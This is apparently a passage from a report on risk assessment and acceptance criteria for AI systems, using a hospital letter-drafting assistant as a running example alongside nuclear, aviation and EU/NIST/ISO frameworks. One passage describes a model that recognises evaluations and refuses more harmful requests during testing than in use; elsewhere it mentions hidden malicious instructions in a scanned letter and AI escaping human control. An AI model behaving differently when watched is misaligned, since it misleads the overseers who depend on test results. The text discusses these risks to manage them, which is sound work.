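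People can also manipulate the ratings. The Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the matrix may lean towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers. It also describes "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one safety issue into several smaller ones. If the hospital listed wrong doses separately for ten similar wards, the expected rate would be one injury per ward every 100 years, instead of one every ten years across the hospital. Each ward would score 4 instead of 8, although patients would be no safer.

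The Ministry of Defence advises using a matrix to decide which issues need closer study, but not to check whether a system meets a numerical target, and never as the only technique for a complex or high-consequence risk. That seems about right. Krisper would replace matrices altogether with numerical ranges, simulation and loss curves, but this goes too far for a first look at fifty hazards, most of which will never justify a simulation.

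### Bands that span orders of magnitude

Quantitative matrices usually make each band ten times as large as the one before. Likelihood and severity can therefore each vary by a factor of ten within a single cell, and the risk by a factor of 100. This is very coarse, but some estimates are no more precise. The hospital's 0.001 probability of swapping patients' records across the whole site was more or less a guess. Reporting it as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" would be more honest and would discourage readers from comparing it with 0.0012.

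Bands are the wrong choice when the evidence is more precise than the bands. The hospital can count the wrong letters that reach patients, and its limit is five a year, so a band of "one to ten a year" would not show whether it had met the limit. Bands can also mislead when the evidence is too uncertain to fit within one band. If the experts' estimates cover three bands, placing the risk in the middle one hides most of the uncertainty. The Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars across the matrix instead of a single point.

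The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) covers 95 national emergency risks, with wide likelihood bands that run from under 0.2% to over 25%. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst that is plausible after experts exclude highly unlikely extremes. A future pandemic has a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. The impact of AI in general appears in a separate analysis of slow-moving risks.

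The register measures likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. Comparing risks in the same band therefore requires care, since a 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year, but over five years it is only about 2% a year.

### Plans that work in many futures

Sometimes assessors have no basis for even a wide range of probabilities. There may be no past cases to count, which Knight called uncertainty, and experts may disagree even about how the harm would happen. Assessors can then compare plans without first agreeing on how likely each future is.

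Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, is the most systematic way to do this. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. With invented numbers of wrong letters a year, the hospital's comparison might look like this:

| Plan for the medicines list | Next model is as good as today's | Clinicians stop reading closely | Next model is much worse | Pharmacy data is out of date |
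|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | 2 | 4 | 40 | 2 |
| Software copies it from the pharmacy system | 3 | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Doctors type it | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

No plan stays within the limit of five wrong letters in every future. But copying exceeds it in only one, so the hospital can look for a way to fix that failure. If a nightly check for outdated pharmacy data cut the 25 wrong letters to five, the revised plan would meet the limit in all four futures. The hospital would not need to know how likely the vendor is to release a bad model.

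The assessor still needs a model that predicts results in each future, a standard for what is good enough, and a wide range of futures. Choosing those futures can involve implicit judgments of probability, since somebody has to decide that a bad update is worth including and a meteorite strike is not. The method also offers no protection against a future that nobody included.

Preparing for consequences that many events share reduces this dependence on imagination. The UK government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams for this reason. The hospital could similarly practise recalling a week's letters, which would help whether a bad update, a software fault or an attack made the recall necessary.

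### Margins and layers

A safety margin makes a system stronger than it is expected to need to be. Engineers design an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the largest load they expect in service. They don't need the probability of a larger load, but they do need to measure load and strength in the same units and have some idea of how wrong the expected load could be. The hospital can use wrong letters per year as its unit. If it designs its checks to let through two a year, the actual number can be 2.5 times that without exceeding its limit of five.

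A safety margin is harder to define for a language model's resistance to misuse. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but a model that refuses a long, elaborate harmful request may comply with a short, oddly worded one. Margins work better for decisions around the model, such as which training data to use. A developer worried about copyright or poisoned data could exclude doubtful sources as well as clearly unacceptable ones.

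Defence in depth places several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. In a typical nuclear power plant, radioactive fuel sits inside metal cladding, a sealed cooling circuit and a containment building. The assessor has to show that no single cause can defeat several barriers, the way one wrong patient record defeated both of the hospital's checks. More layers can also add new ways to fail, as Perrow warned.

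Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the failure seems. They think AI should do the same, but that firm guarantees about a model's behaviour are hard to obtain because models are opaque. Ordinary software around the model can still enforce some fixed requirements. For example, the hospital can block every letter whose doses differ from the pharmacy's, without knowing why the model made the error or how often it will happen.

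### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. Under the moderate version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The strongest is close to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Before anyone suggested the nightly check, a hospital following maximin would have chosen typing by doctors, because the worst outcome in the table for that option was 15 wrong letters, compared with 25 or 40 for the others.

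The economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by maximin. Someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and a wonderful one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane might crash. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary rule would also forbid the precautions it requires, since regulating and doing nothing both carry risks. If the hospital bans the assistant because it might cause a death, patients might still die from tired doctors' errors.

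The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied by limiting when maximin applies. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities and must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The alternatives must have possible outcomes that are unacceptable, and these threats must be realistic. Maximin therefore does not apply to the Chicago example, because people know roughly how safe flying is and care a good deal about their jobs.

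The second condition is the hardest to meet for the most capable AI models. Someone who expects a new model to cure diseases will not agree that the gains from releasing it matter little. The argument is stronger for a delay than for a permanent ban, because a delay gives up less of the benefit. In either case, the assessor has to describe a credible route to the worst outcome and count the harm that caution would cause.

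### A catalogue of strategies for language models

*On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 100 strategies, including margins, layers and precaution. The collection began with interviews about a decade earlier, in which experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering described remarkably similar ways of dealing with uncertainty. Gutfraind added strategies from more interviews, personal experience, articles, and books on fields as different as military science, project management and biology.

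Each candidate strategy had to reduce risk or uncertainty, help people choose under uncertainty, or help them benefit from it. It also had to differ from the strategies already collected and have uses in at least two fields. After finding about 60, Gutfraind compared and sorted them into categories, eventually settling on six. The largest were formal procedures, with 42 strategies, and structural designs, with 39.

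In 2025 Gutfraind and the risk analyst Vicki Bier applied the catalogue to systems built on language models in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*. They used five groups and left out strategies for profiting from uncertainty:

| Group | What the strategies do | Example for a system built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Help the system withstand surprises | Different kinds of filter on inputs and outputs; handing over to a person when something looks wrong |
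| Reactive | Detect trouble early and contain it | Automatic detection of unusual behaviour |
| Formal | Search for risks by a set procedure | HAZOP or fault trees before launch |
| Adversarial | Counter an opponent who adapts | Deception and randomised checks |
| Multi-stage | Use early steps to improve later choices | Controlled prototypes before public release |

"Non-probabilistic" is a loose label, since the catalogue's strategies include probabilistic risk management. A strategy's use in two fields shows only that people found it worth adopting, not how much risk it removes. The best test so far was on an existing system that answered questions from a knowledge base and sometimes invented facts. Reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to that problem, and found that the team had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests that the catalogue is a good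 source of ideas, but the percentages do not show that the system invented fewer facts.

Gutfraind and Bier choose among the strategies by first considering the consequences of failure, the available resources and whether anyone might attack the system. A simple internal reporting tool may need only sound design and access controls, while more valuable systems justify monitoring, incident teams and formal hazard searches. For a detailed choice, the 2023 paper suggests a grid with risks as rows and controls as columns. A computer can then find the most efficient set of controls that covers every risk. However, the grid treats weak and strong controls the same, so the hospital's warning banner and its automatic dose check would both "cover" wrong doses.

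### Opponents who adapt

Past frequencies are less useful when an attacker learns. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which the attacker learns from the first 100 failed attempts when designing the next one. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent, like rolls of a die, will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

Some defences work without predicting the attacker's next move. A developer can reduce the number of ways into a system, put barriers between users and sensitive data, and store copies in several places. The hospital could prevent its assistant from opening any record except the current patient's. A malicious instruction hidden in a scanned letter could then corrupt one summary but could not collect other patients' data, however it was worded.

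Other strategies make the defender harder to predict. Suppose an AI company can closely review one account in five. If it always reviews the newest accounts, attackers will buy old ones. If it chooses at random, every account has a 20% chance of review whatever the attackers do, and a group that needs ten accounts has about an 11% chance that none of them is reviewed. The company must still recognise misuse when it reviews an account. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* also recommends secrecy, deception, and decoy targets that reveal an intruder, and proposes using such strategies against language models themselves as they become more capable.

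The paper states that game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can guarantee security even against opponents with large resources. But the guarantee covers only the moves the analyst included. Random reviews don't stop an attacker who steals the model and runs it on another computer, so the company also needs people to keep looking for moves its analysis left out.

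## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The hospital's event tree predicts 0.1 injuries a year from wrong doses, or one every ten years. To decide whether that is too many, the hospital needs an acceptance criterion: a rule, set beforehand, about which risks it will accept. Aviation and nuclear regulators have written such rules for decades, often as a single number.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

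The US Federal Aviation Administration's target for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely is less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 plane-years, which assumes that planes fly nonstop. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 33 years to fly a billion hours.

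How strict a limit is depends on its unit as well as its number. If an AI developer applied this limit per conversation instead of per flight hour, a chatbot that held a billion conversations a day could cause one disaster a day and stay within the limit. A yearly limit on disasters across all conversations would not allow more of them as the product became more popular.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels for a person's yearly risk of dying from accidents at a nuclear site. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the upper level is 1 in 10,000 and the lower level is 1 in 1,000,000. Risks above the upper level are unacceptable, those between the two are tolerable, and those below the lower level are broadly acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give these levels "per plant-year",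 and Ziosi and colleagues repeat that unit. But ONR's levels apply to one person's yearly risk from all the facilities on a site combined. If the upper level applied to each reactor instead, the yearly risk to a neighbour of a four-reactor site could reach 4 in 10,000.

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish scattered deaths from a catastrophe. If 10,000 people live near a site and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from an accident each year, about one person might die every year, or one accident in 10,000 years might kill everybody. ONR therefore has another pair of levels for accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower is 1 in 10 million. An accident that killed all 10,000 people once in 10,000 years would be ten times more frequent than the upper level.

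ONR tells its inspectors to use these figures as approximate guidelines and to take a pessimistic view of estimates that only just meet them. It also warns against arguing over small refinements to a calculation, because moving an estimate across a target does not make an unsafe plant safe.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The operator of a plant that meets the upper level must still try to reduce its risks further. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* explains that British law makes those who create risks responsible for reducing them "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must add a safety measure unless the money, time or effort required is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

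Suppose an automatic dose check would cost the hospital £20,000 a year and prevent 0.04 injuries a year, and the hospital values preventing an injury at £200,000. The benefit is £8,000 a year, so the check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, the hospital has to decide whether paying 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. It must buy the check if it sets the limit at three times the benefit, but not if it sets it at twice. ONR expects operators to accept a greater disproportion where the risk is higher, so the check might be compulsory only on higher-risk wards.

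Below the lower level, ONR's inspectors stop asking for improvements, but the 2014 principles do not give the operator "the option of stopping at this level". If a further improvement is reasonably practicable, the law still requires it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from July 2026, renames the lower level from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level". It explains that the level shows inspectors where to direct their attention and is not a target for operators. The draft keeps the figures for deaths from accidents, but it raises the lower level for a member of the public's yearly radiation dose during normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. ONR's reasons include how accurately such small doses can be measured.

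Koessler and colleagues report that critics of ALARP find it vague and think it encourages harmful risk aversion and holds back innovation. The UK government has some sympathy with these critics. It plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*.

ALARP is useful for generative AI because it can work when nobody knows the total risk. The hospital can justify labelling its two medicines lists if the labels cost almost nothing and plainly prevent some errors. But ALARP depends on knowing what good practice is. ONR does not allow operators to use cost-benefit analysis to undermine established good practice, and few AI safeguards have been around long enough to count as established. A developer could truthfully report that it had done everything practicable and still release a dangerous model,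 because nobody had yet invented a safeguard that worked. ALARP therefore needs to be combined with an upper limit on risk, as it is in nuclear power.

### From a tolerance to two indicators

Campos and colleagues start with a limit on acceptable risk, which they call a risk tolerance. They prefer to state it as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a probability for a described event, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

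The developer cannot measure that probability directly, so it translates the tolerance into thresholds for measurable proxies, using key risk indicators (KRIs) for the danger and key control indicators (KCIs) for the safeguards. An if-then rule links each KRI threshold to a KCI threshold. In a hypothetical example, if a model scores 60% on the hacking tests in Cybench, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

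The hospital's event tree can supply a pair of its own. Suppose the hospital sets a tolerance of 0.05 injuries a year, half of what the tree predicts. Its KRI is *e*, the share of drafts with a wrong dose, and its KCI is *m*, the share of those errors that clinicians miss. The other numbers stay as they were, with 20,000 summaries a year, a pharmacist who misses 20% of the errors that reach her, and a 5% chance that a wrong letter injures the patient. The expected number of injuries a year is then

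20,000 × *e* × *m* × 0.20 × 0.05 = 200 × *e* × *m*.

Any two of the three quantities fix the third:

| What the hospital fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.05 injuries a year, error rate of 0.5% | Clinicians may miss at most 5% of wrong doses |
| Tolerance of 0.05 injuries a year, miss rate of 10% | At most 0.25% of drafts may contain a wrong dose |
| Error rate of 0.5%, miss rate of 10% | The hospital is accepting 0.1 injuries a year |

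The last row describes the hospital before it chose a tolerance. By buying this model and relying on these checks, it had already accepted 0.1 injuries a year, though nobody had written the figure down. Campos and colleagues similarly criticize AI developers, whose choice of safeguards implies a tolerance that most outsiders cannot work out.

The 5% threshold is right only if the clinician and the pharmacist miss errors independently. Five wrong doses a year come from errors in the record that neither of them can see. These alone would cause 0.25 injuries a year, five times the tolerance. Clinicians could not offset that by being more careful, so the hospital has to correct the records first. After that, the estimate falls to 0.05 injuries a year, which just meets the tolerance.

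The threshold also depends on the least certain number in the tree, the chance that a wrong letter injures the patient. If that chance is 1% instead of 5%, clinicians can miss 25% of the errors. If it is 20%, they can miss only 1.25%. Even a 5% miss rate is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the hospital would have to see clinicians catch 59 wrong doses in a row, which is about seven months' worth. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links between indicators and risk remain hard to establish for AI.

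Under their scheme, a developer that cannot reach the required KCI threshold must pause development until it can. This could happen often. They observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks from the most capable models, so in practice a developer can adjust little besides its model's capabilities.

A tolerance is also meant to cover everything the system might do. If the hospital allowed 0.05 injuries a year for each of ten hazards, it would be accepting one injury every two years. Campos and colleagues therefore compare the tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among different capabilities and their risks. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar budget, with a limit for each component of an AI system's risk, but it measures risk as expected harm, which can obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Koessler and colleagues recount that US space regulators instead combined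 their limits for rocket launches, replacing separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. This simplified licensing and hardly changed the total.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of damage. A capability threshold is instead an ability that requires extra safeguards once a model has it, such as giving workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act also has a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training, but Koessler and colleagues would use such thresholds only to pick out models for closer study.

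In principle, they think risk thresholds are better. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a developer can express cyber and biological risks in the same units and allocate its safety effort accordingly. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder to see a risk estimate and then decide it is acceptable. And a risk threshold lets the developer find the cheapest safeguard that works.

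A risk threshold is only as reliable as the risk estimate compared with it. Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents, and because companies understand their models while governments have the intelligence about attackers. A strict threshold also gives analysts an incentive to estimate low. If an estimate is the product of five uncertain factors, an analyst who lowers each by 20% cuts the estimate by about two thirds, even though each change may look reasonable. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each factor to a different assessor so that nobody can control the overall estimate.

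As a compromise, they recommended that a company first set a risk threshold, then model how harm could occur and work out the level of capability at which the risk would cross that threshold. The company should base its decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds and treat direct risk estimates as one consideration among several.

Companies have adopted the capability thresholds more readily than the risk thresholds behind them. Capability thresholds are easier to use because a company can test a model's abilities in-house before release, and the results are much less uncertain than an estimate of how people will use the model. Using them also lets a company avoid publishing how many deaths it would accept, which is presumably another reason companies prefer them.

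A capability threshold, like the tests behind it, tends to leave out how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make the threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it. It can also make the threshold too lax. If a company gives ten times as many people access to the same model, the risk probably rises, but the model has crossed no new threshold.

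Since 2024, researchers have made risk estimates more practical. Murray and colleagues designed their method so that decision-makers could compare its results with a risk threshold, although SaferAI does not yet recommend using the exact figures from its cyber models. Company practice has changed less. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that acceptance criteria for the most capable models were still mostly capability thresholds. They add that safeguards become harder to justify when the criteria are not tied to a concrete harm. The 2024 compromise still looks right, mainly because the risk estimates are still weak.

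However, test results lose some of their advantage if a model can recognise a test. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it detects an evaluation and 90% otherwise. It complies with one harmful request in a hundred during testing but one in ten in use, so the KCI makes the safeguards look ten times as good as they are. A model that performs worse in tests than in use would distort the KRI in the same way. Running more of the same tests would not help, because the model could recognise those too. The hospital can avoid this problem by counting errors in letters it has sent, but a developer needs to assess the risk of attacks with biological weapons before any occur.

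### Marginal risk and its baselines

Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline situation. Cybercrime, for example, existed before language models, so it would make little sense to hold one model to a limit on all cybercrime. Withholding a model that helps criminals no more than an ordinary internet search protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, and total risk where AI creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control.

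They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. European transport regulators have long used a similar rule, known by its French acronym GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found AI developers comparing their models with human performance, with the world at an earlier date, with their own previous model, and with competitors' models. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a company releases ten successors to a model, each 20% riskier than the one before. The tenth is about 6.2 times (1.2¹⁰) as risky as the original. A rule that allowed an increase of up to 25% over the previous model would permit all ten releases. If the rule instead measured the increase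 from the original model, it would block the second release, which is 44% riskier than the original.

Comparing models with competitors' models can produce the same climb across an industry. Koessler and colleagues also worry about counting the models that rivals are expected to release, since each company could then act recklessly in the expectation that others will. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope and advises against using every available model as the baseline, because some widely available ones lack adequate safeguards. It suggests comparing a model with standard tools such as internet searches instead.

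It also asks developers to identify, at a minimum, any "substantial" increase in marginal risk, which it defines as greater than detectable. But what is detectable depends on the size of the study. The biology trial with 153 novices had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A company that recruited 30 people would have an even lower chance, and could report no substantial increase. It would be safer to apply the limit to the top of the confidence interval, because a small study's wider interval would then count against the company that ran it.

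A fixed baseline can overstate the harm a release causes. If attackers can already download a capable model, a company that releases a similar one adds little risk, but a comparison with 2022 would attribute to it harm that would have happened anyway. This is a fair defence of any single release, but every developer can use it, and ten releases that each pass a marginal risk test can still add up to a sixfold increase in risk. It seems best to use marginal risk to judge what one release contributes and a fixed limit on total risk to judge how much the public is bearing. No company can enforce the limit on total risk alone, because the total also depends on its competitors.

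### Who should choose the level

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A company that sets its own tolerance is partly deciding how much risk other people must bear. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to state a tolerance publicly, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

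Even in British nuclear power, it is not settled who decides how much risk is acceptable, half a century after the 1974 law behind ALARP. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) concluded that the government, not individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. A ministerial statement to Parliament then promised an independent expert panel to review the framework. Reed Smith gave June 2026 as the deadline, but in late July ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final principles.

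No formula determines how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues identify three methods that regulators have used to decide. One is to compare a risk with those that people already accept, such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas a patient may not know that software drafted a letter they received.

Another method is to copy the risk limit used in a different industry. Many regulators have settled on 1 in a million a year as the acceptable risk of death for an individual, but their limits for disasters vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one survey found acceptable levels from 1 in a million a year down to 1 in 100 billion. A risk of 1 in a million is acceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but anything above 1 in a billion is unacceptable under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. An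 AI regulator could therefore defend a very wide range of limits by choosing which industry to copy.

The third method is to compare costs and benefits, which few regulators have done systematically. Maritime regulators took aviation as their example, estimated its benefits from company revenues, and calculated the benefit per death. Estimating benefits from revenue would work poorly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in the revenue of the company whose model helped make it.

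Because of these gaps, the choice is largely political, which strengthens the argument for making it in public. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input and for panels that represent different interests. The hospital could similarly put patients on the committee that sets its tolerance of 0.05. A public body would still need to check the estimates developers submit, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to produce their own.

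### Harms to rights

Under a risk tolerance, harm is acceptable if it is rare enough or if the benefits are large enough. Some harms do not seem to fit this rule. If the assistant wrote worse letters for patients who speak through an interpreter, the time saved for doctors would not excuse it. Ziosi and colleagues write that capability-based criteria suit risks to fundamental rights poorly, since a model's performance alone does not reveal them. They cite Yeung (2025) for the view that translating such harms into the language of risk management raises serious conceptual and practical problems. To use a single severity scale, the hospital would have to decide how many overdoses are as bad as one act of discrimination. On the rights view, no such number exists, and choosing one means accepting that the right can be traded away.

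One reply is that a limit does not have to let wider benefits justify any level of risk to an individual. A fundamental principle in ONR's 2026 draft is that no individual may bear an unacceptable risk of harm, and it contains no exception for plants that supply a lot of electricity. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds are based mostly on overall welfare, but they argue that regulators can design them to reflect other principles too. US oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Koessler and colleagues also do not propose risk thresholds as the only criterion.

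The hospital can apply this to its letters. Suppose 1,000 of its 20,000 patients a year need an interpreter, and 2.4% of their drafts contain a wrong dose, six times the 0.4% rate for everyone else. That makes 24 drafts with a wrong dose in the first group and 76 in the second, so the overall rate is still 0.5% and the hospital's KRI shows nothing unusual. If each group had its own 0.5% limit, the drafts for patients who need an interpreter would exceed it, and better letters for the majority could not offset that.

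A limit of zero is unworkable, even for someone who rejects all trade-offs. Tired doctors also treat patients unequally at times, and a hospital that had to rule out any chance of this could not open. The limit therefore has to allow some probability that a right will be violated, without any allowance for benefits to other people. Ziosi and colleagues point to existing proposals for thresholds on discrimination and deception.

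This answers much of the objection, but it does not cover rights that have nothing to do with frequency. A patient may be entitled to know that a machine drafted the letter, or to have a person reconsider a decision. The hospital either provides for these rights or doesn't, and it should settle this before calculating any risk.

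## How standards and regulators turn the theory into required steps

The main official texts on AI list steps for a company to carry out and things for it to record, but they set no figure for acceptable risk and let the company decide how much to accept. By contrast, an inspector at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can compare an operator's estimate of risk with a published figure. Several of the AI texts are voluntary, and one of the most important legal duties on AI will not apply until the end of 2027.

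### NIST's four functions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. According to NIST, the framework is voluntary and more than 240 organisations contributed to it. It covers any kind of AI and divides risk management into four functions. In *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) summarise "govern" as oversight and accountability, "map" as describing the context and the people affected, "measure" as assessing likelihood and impact, and "manage" as choosing controls and monitoring them.

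At the hospital, governing includes deciding who can switch the assistant off. To map the risk, the hospital records what the assistant is for, which wards use it and whom it affects, including patients who never see the software. To measure the risk, it counts wrong doses and the share that clinicians catch. It also has to document what it cannot measure, such as the chance that a wrong letter injures someone. Managing means deciding whether to go ahead, ranking the fixes and recording the risk that remains. The framework also calls for the hospital to determine and document its risk tolerance, but does not prescribe a tolerance or a method of analysis.

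NIST added a Generative AI Profile in July 2024. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unsigned summary, lists the Profile's 12 risks, several of which closely match the hospital's problems. "Confabulation" covers a dose the model invents, "human-AI configuration" covers clinicians who trust the drafts too much, and "value chain and component integration" covers a vendor's update that changes the drafts. Irigoyen and colleagues highlight two of the measures the Profile adds, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. The Profile works best as a checklist, like the taxonomies from MIT and IBM.

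NIST is revising the framework but had not published a second version by May 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The Profile's current list includes information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias, so the next edition may list fewer hazards. The omitted hazards would still exist, so a company that uses the Profile to search for hazards has a reason to keep a second list.

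### What a certificate covers

The two main international standards on AI risk date from 2023, and Ziosi and colleagues still cited those editions in April 2026. ISO/IEC 23894 provides guidance that follows the stages of ISO 31000 and adds material specific to AI, such as a list of common risk sources. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, objectives and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

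Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must define a process for assessing AI risk that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. The organisation must consider consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, estimate their likelihoods, and compare the results with its own criteria. It must document all this and explain why it has left out any of the standard's listed controls. It must also assess separately how its AI systems could affect people.

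Each organisation chooses its own criteria, so a hospital with a limit of five wrong letters a year and one with a limit of fifty can both earn the same certificate by following their own procedures. The requirement for consistent results is also harder to meet than it looks. The two hospital teams that analysed the same antibiotics both followed a well-known method, but their total scores differed by a factor of four.

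Ziosi and colleagues find that most AI-specific risk standards, including these two, were written for narrow systems before general-purpose models became common. The difference matters from the first stage, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues also report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

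New standards could close only some of these gaps. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists have no consensus, problems where leading AI developers' practices conflict with established risk management, and problems that persist because companies have not done what experts already agree on. A standards committee can help with the last kind by writing down the agreed practice, but it cannot supply a reliable way to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe if researchers have not found one. The finding matters less to the hospital, whose assistant has one defined purpose and so resembles the systems these standards were written for.

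### The EU Code: finding the risks

The EU has the most detailed rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that providers can follow to meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's chapter on safety and security may shape expectations well beyond Europe.

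The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow that chapter, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to narrow the group. The experts included Marta Ziosi, who later led the *Open Problems* review, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2024 paper on risk thresholds.

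*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which is based on the probability and severity of harm. A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will assess risk, its criteria for accepting risk, and when it expects to have a model that reaches the next level of risk. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models.

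For each model, the signatory then identifies systemic risks. The Code requires it to include four: harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatory must also list other possible risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, using information about similar models, incidents and near misses, and then decide which are systemic. The fixed list prevents it from overlooking the best-known dangers, and the open search is meant to catch others, though the signatory decides where that search ends.

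For each risk it identifies, the signatory develops scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and level of detail. That wording could allow either one scenario for a weapon or a hundred. The choice matters because the later steps build on these scenarios, and the estimate is unlikely to include a route to harm that none of them covers.

### Modelling and estimating

The analysis begins with information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents, forecasts, expert interviews and consultations with people the model might affect. The signatory then tests the model and must include open-ended tests designed to reveal unexpected behaviour. Next, it models the risk using "at least state-of-the-art" methods and the scenarios it developed earlier. The Code does not name a method. SaferAI's six steps would presumably qualify, but because researchers have not agreed on what the state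 of the art is, a much simpler diagram might too.

Every signatory must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, so a list of test scores is not enough. This requirement addresses the main objection that Ziosi and colleagues raise to capability tests. But the Code permits estimates in very different formats. Its examples include a single word, such as "moderate", and a pair of ratings, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The most precise example is a pair of ranges, one in percent and one in euros.

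With invented figures, the last of these might be a 1–5% chance of damage between €100 million and €1 billion, which gives an expected loss between €1 million and €50 million. This range is wide, but later evidence could show it to be wrong, whereas hardly any evidence could refute a rating of "moderate". The Code's example of a numerical format also has no time period. A careful signatory should add one, because a 5% chance per year is a very different risk from a 5% chance over the model's whole life.

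The signatory includes the estimate in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. It must also explain the assumptions about how people will use the model, a requirement close to Aven's proposal that assessors state the knowledge behind a probability. The signatory must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities, which is similar to comparing residual risk with inherent risk. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the Office can judge the results for itself.

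Five samples can show what a test was like, but they reveal little about how often something goes wrong. If a tenth of the transcripts had a serious scoring flaw, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five did. The Office can ask for more samples, and would have to in order to check how often a flaw occurs.

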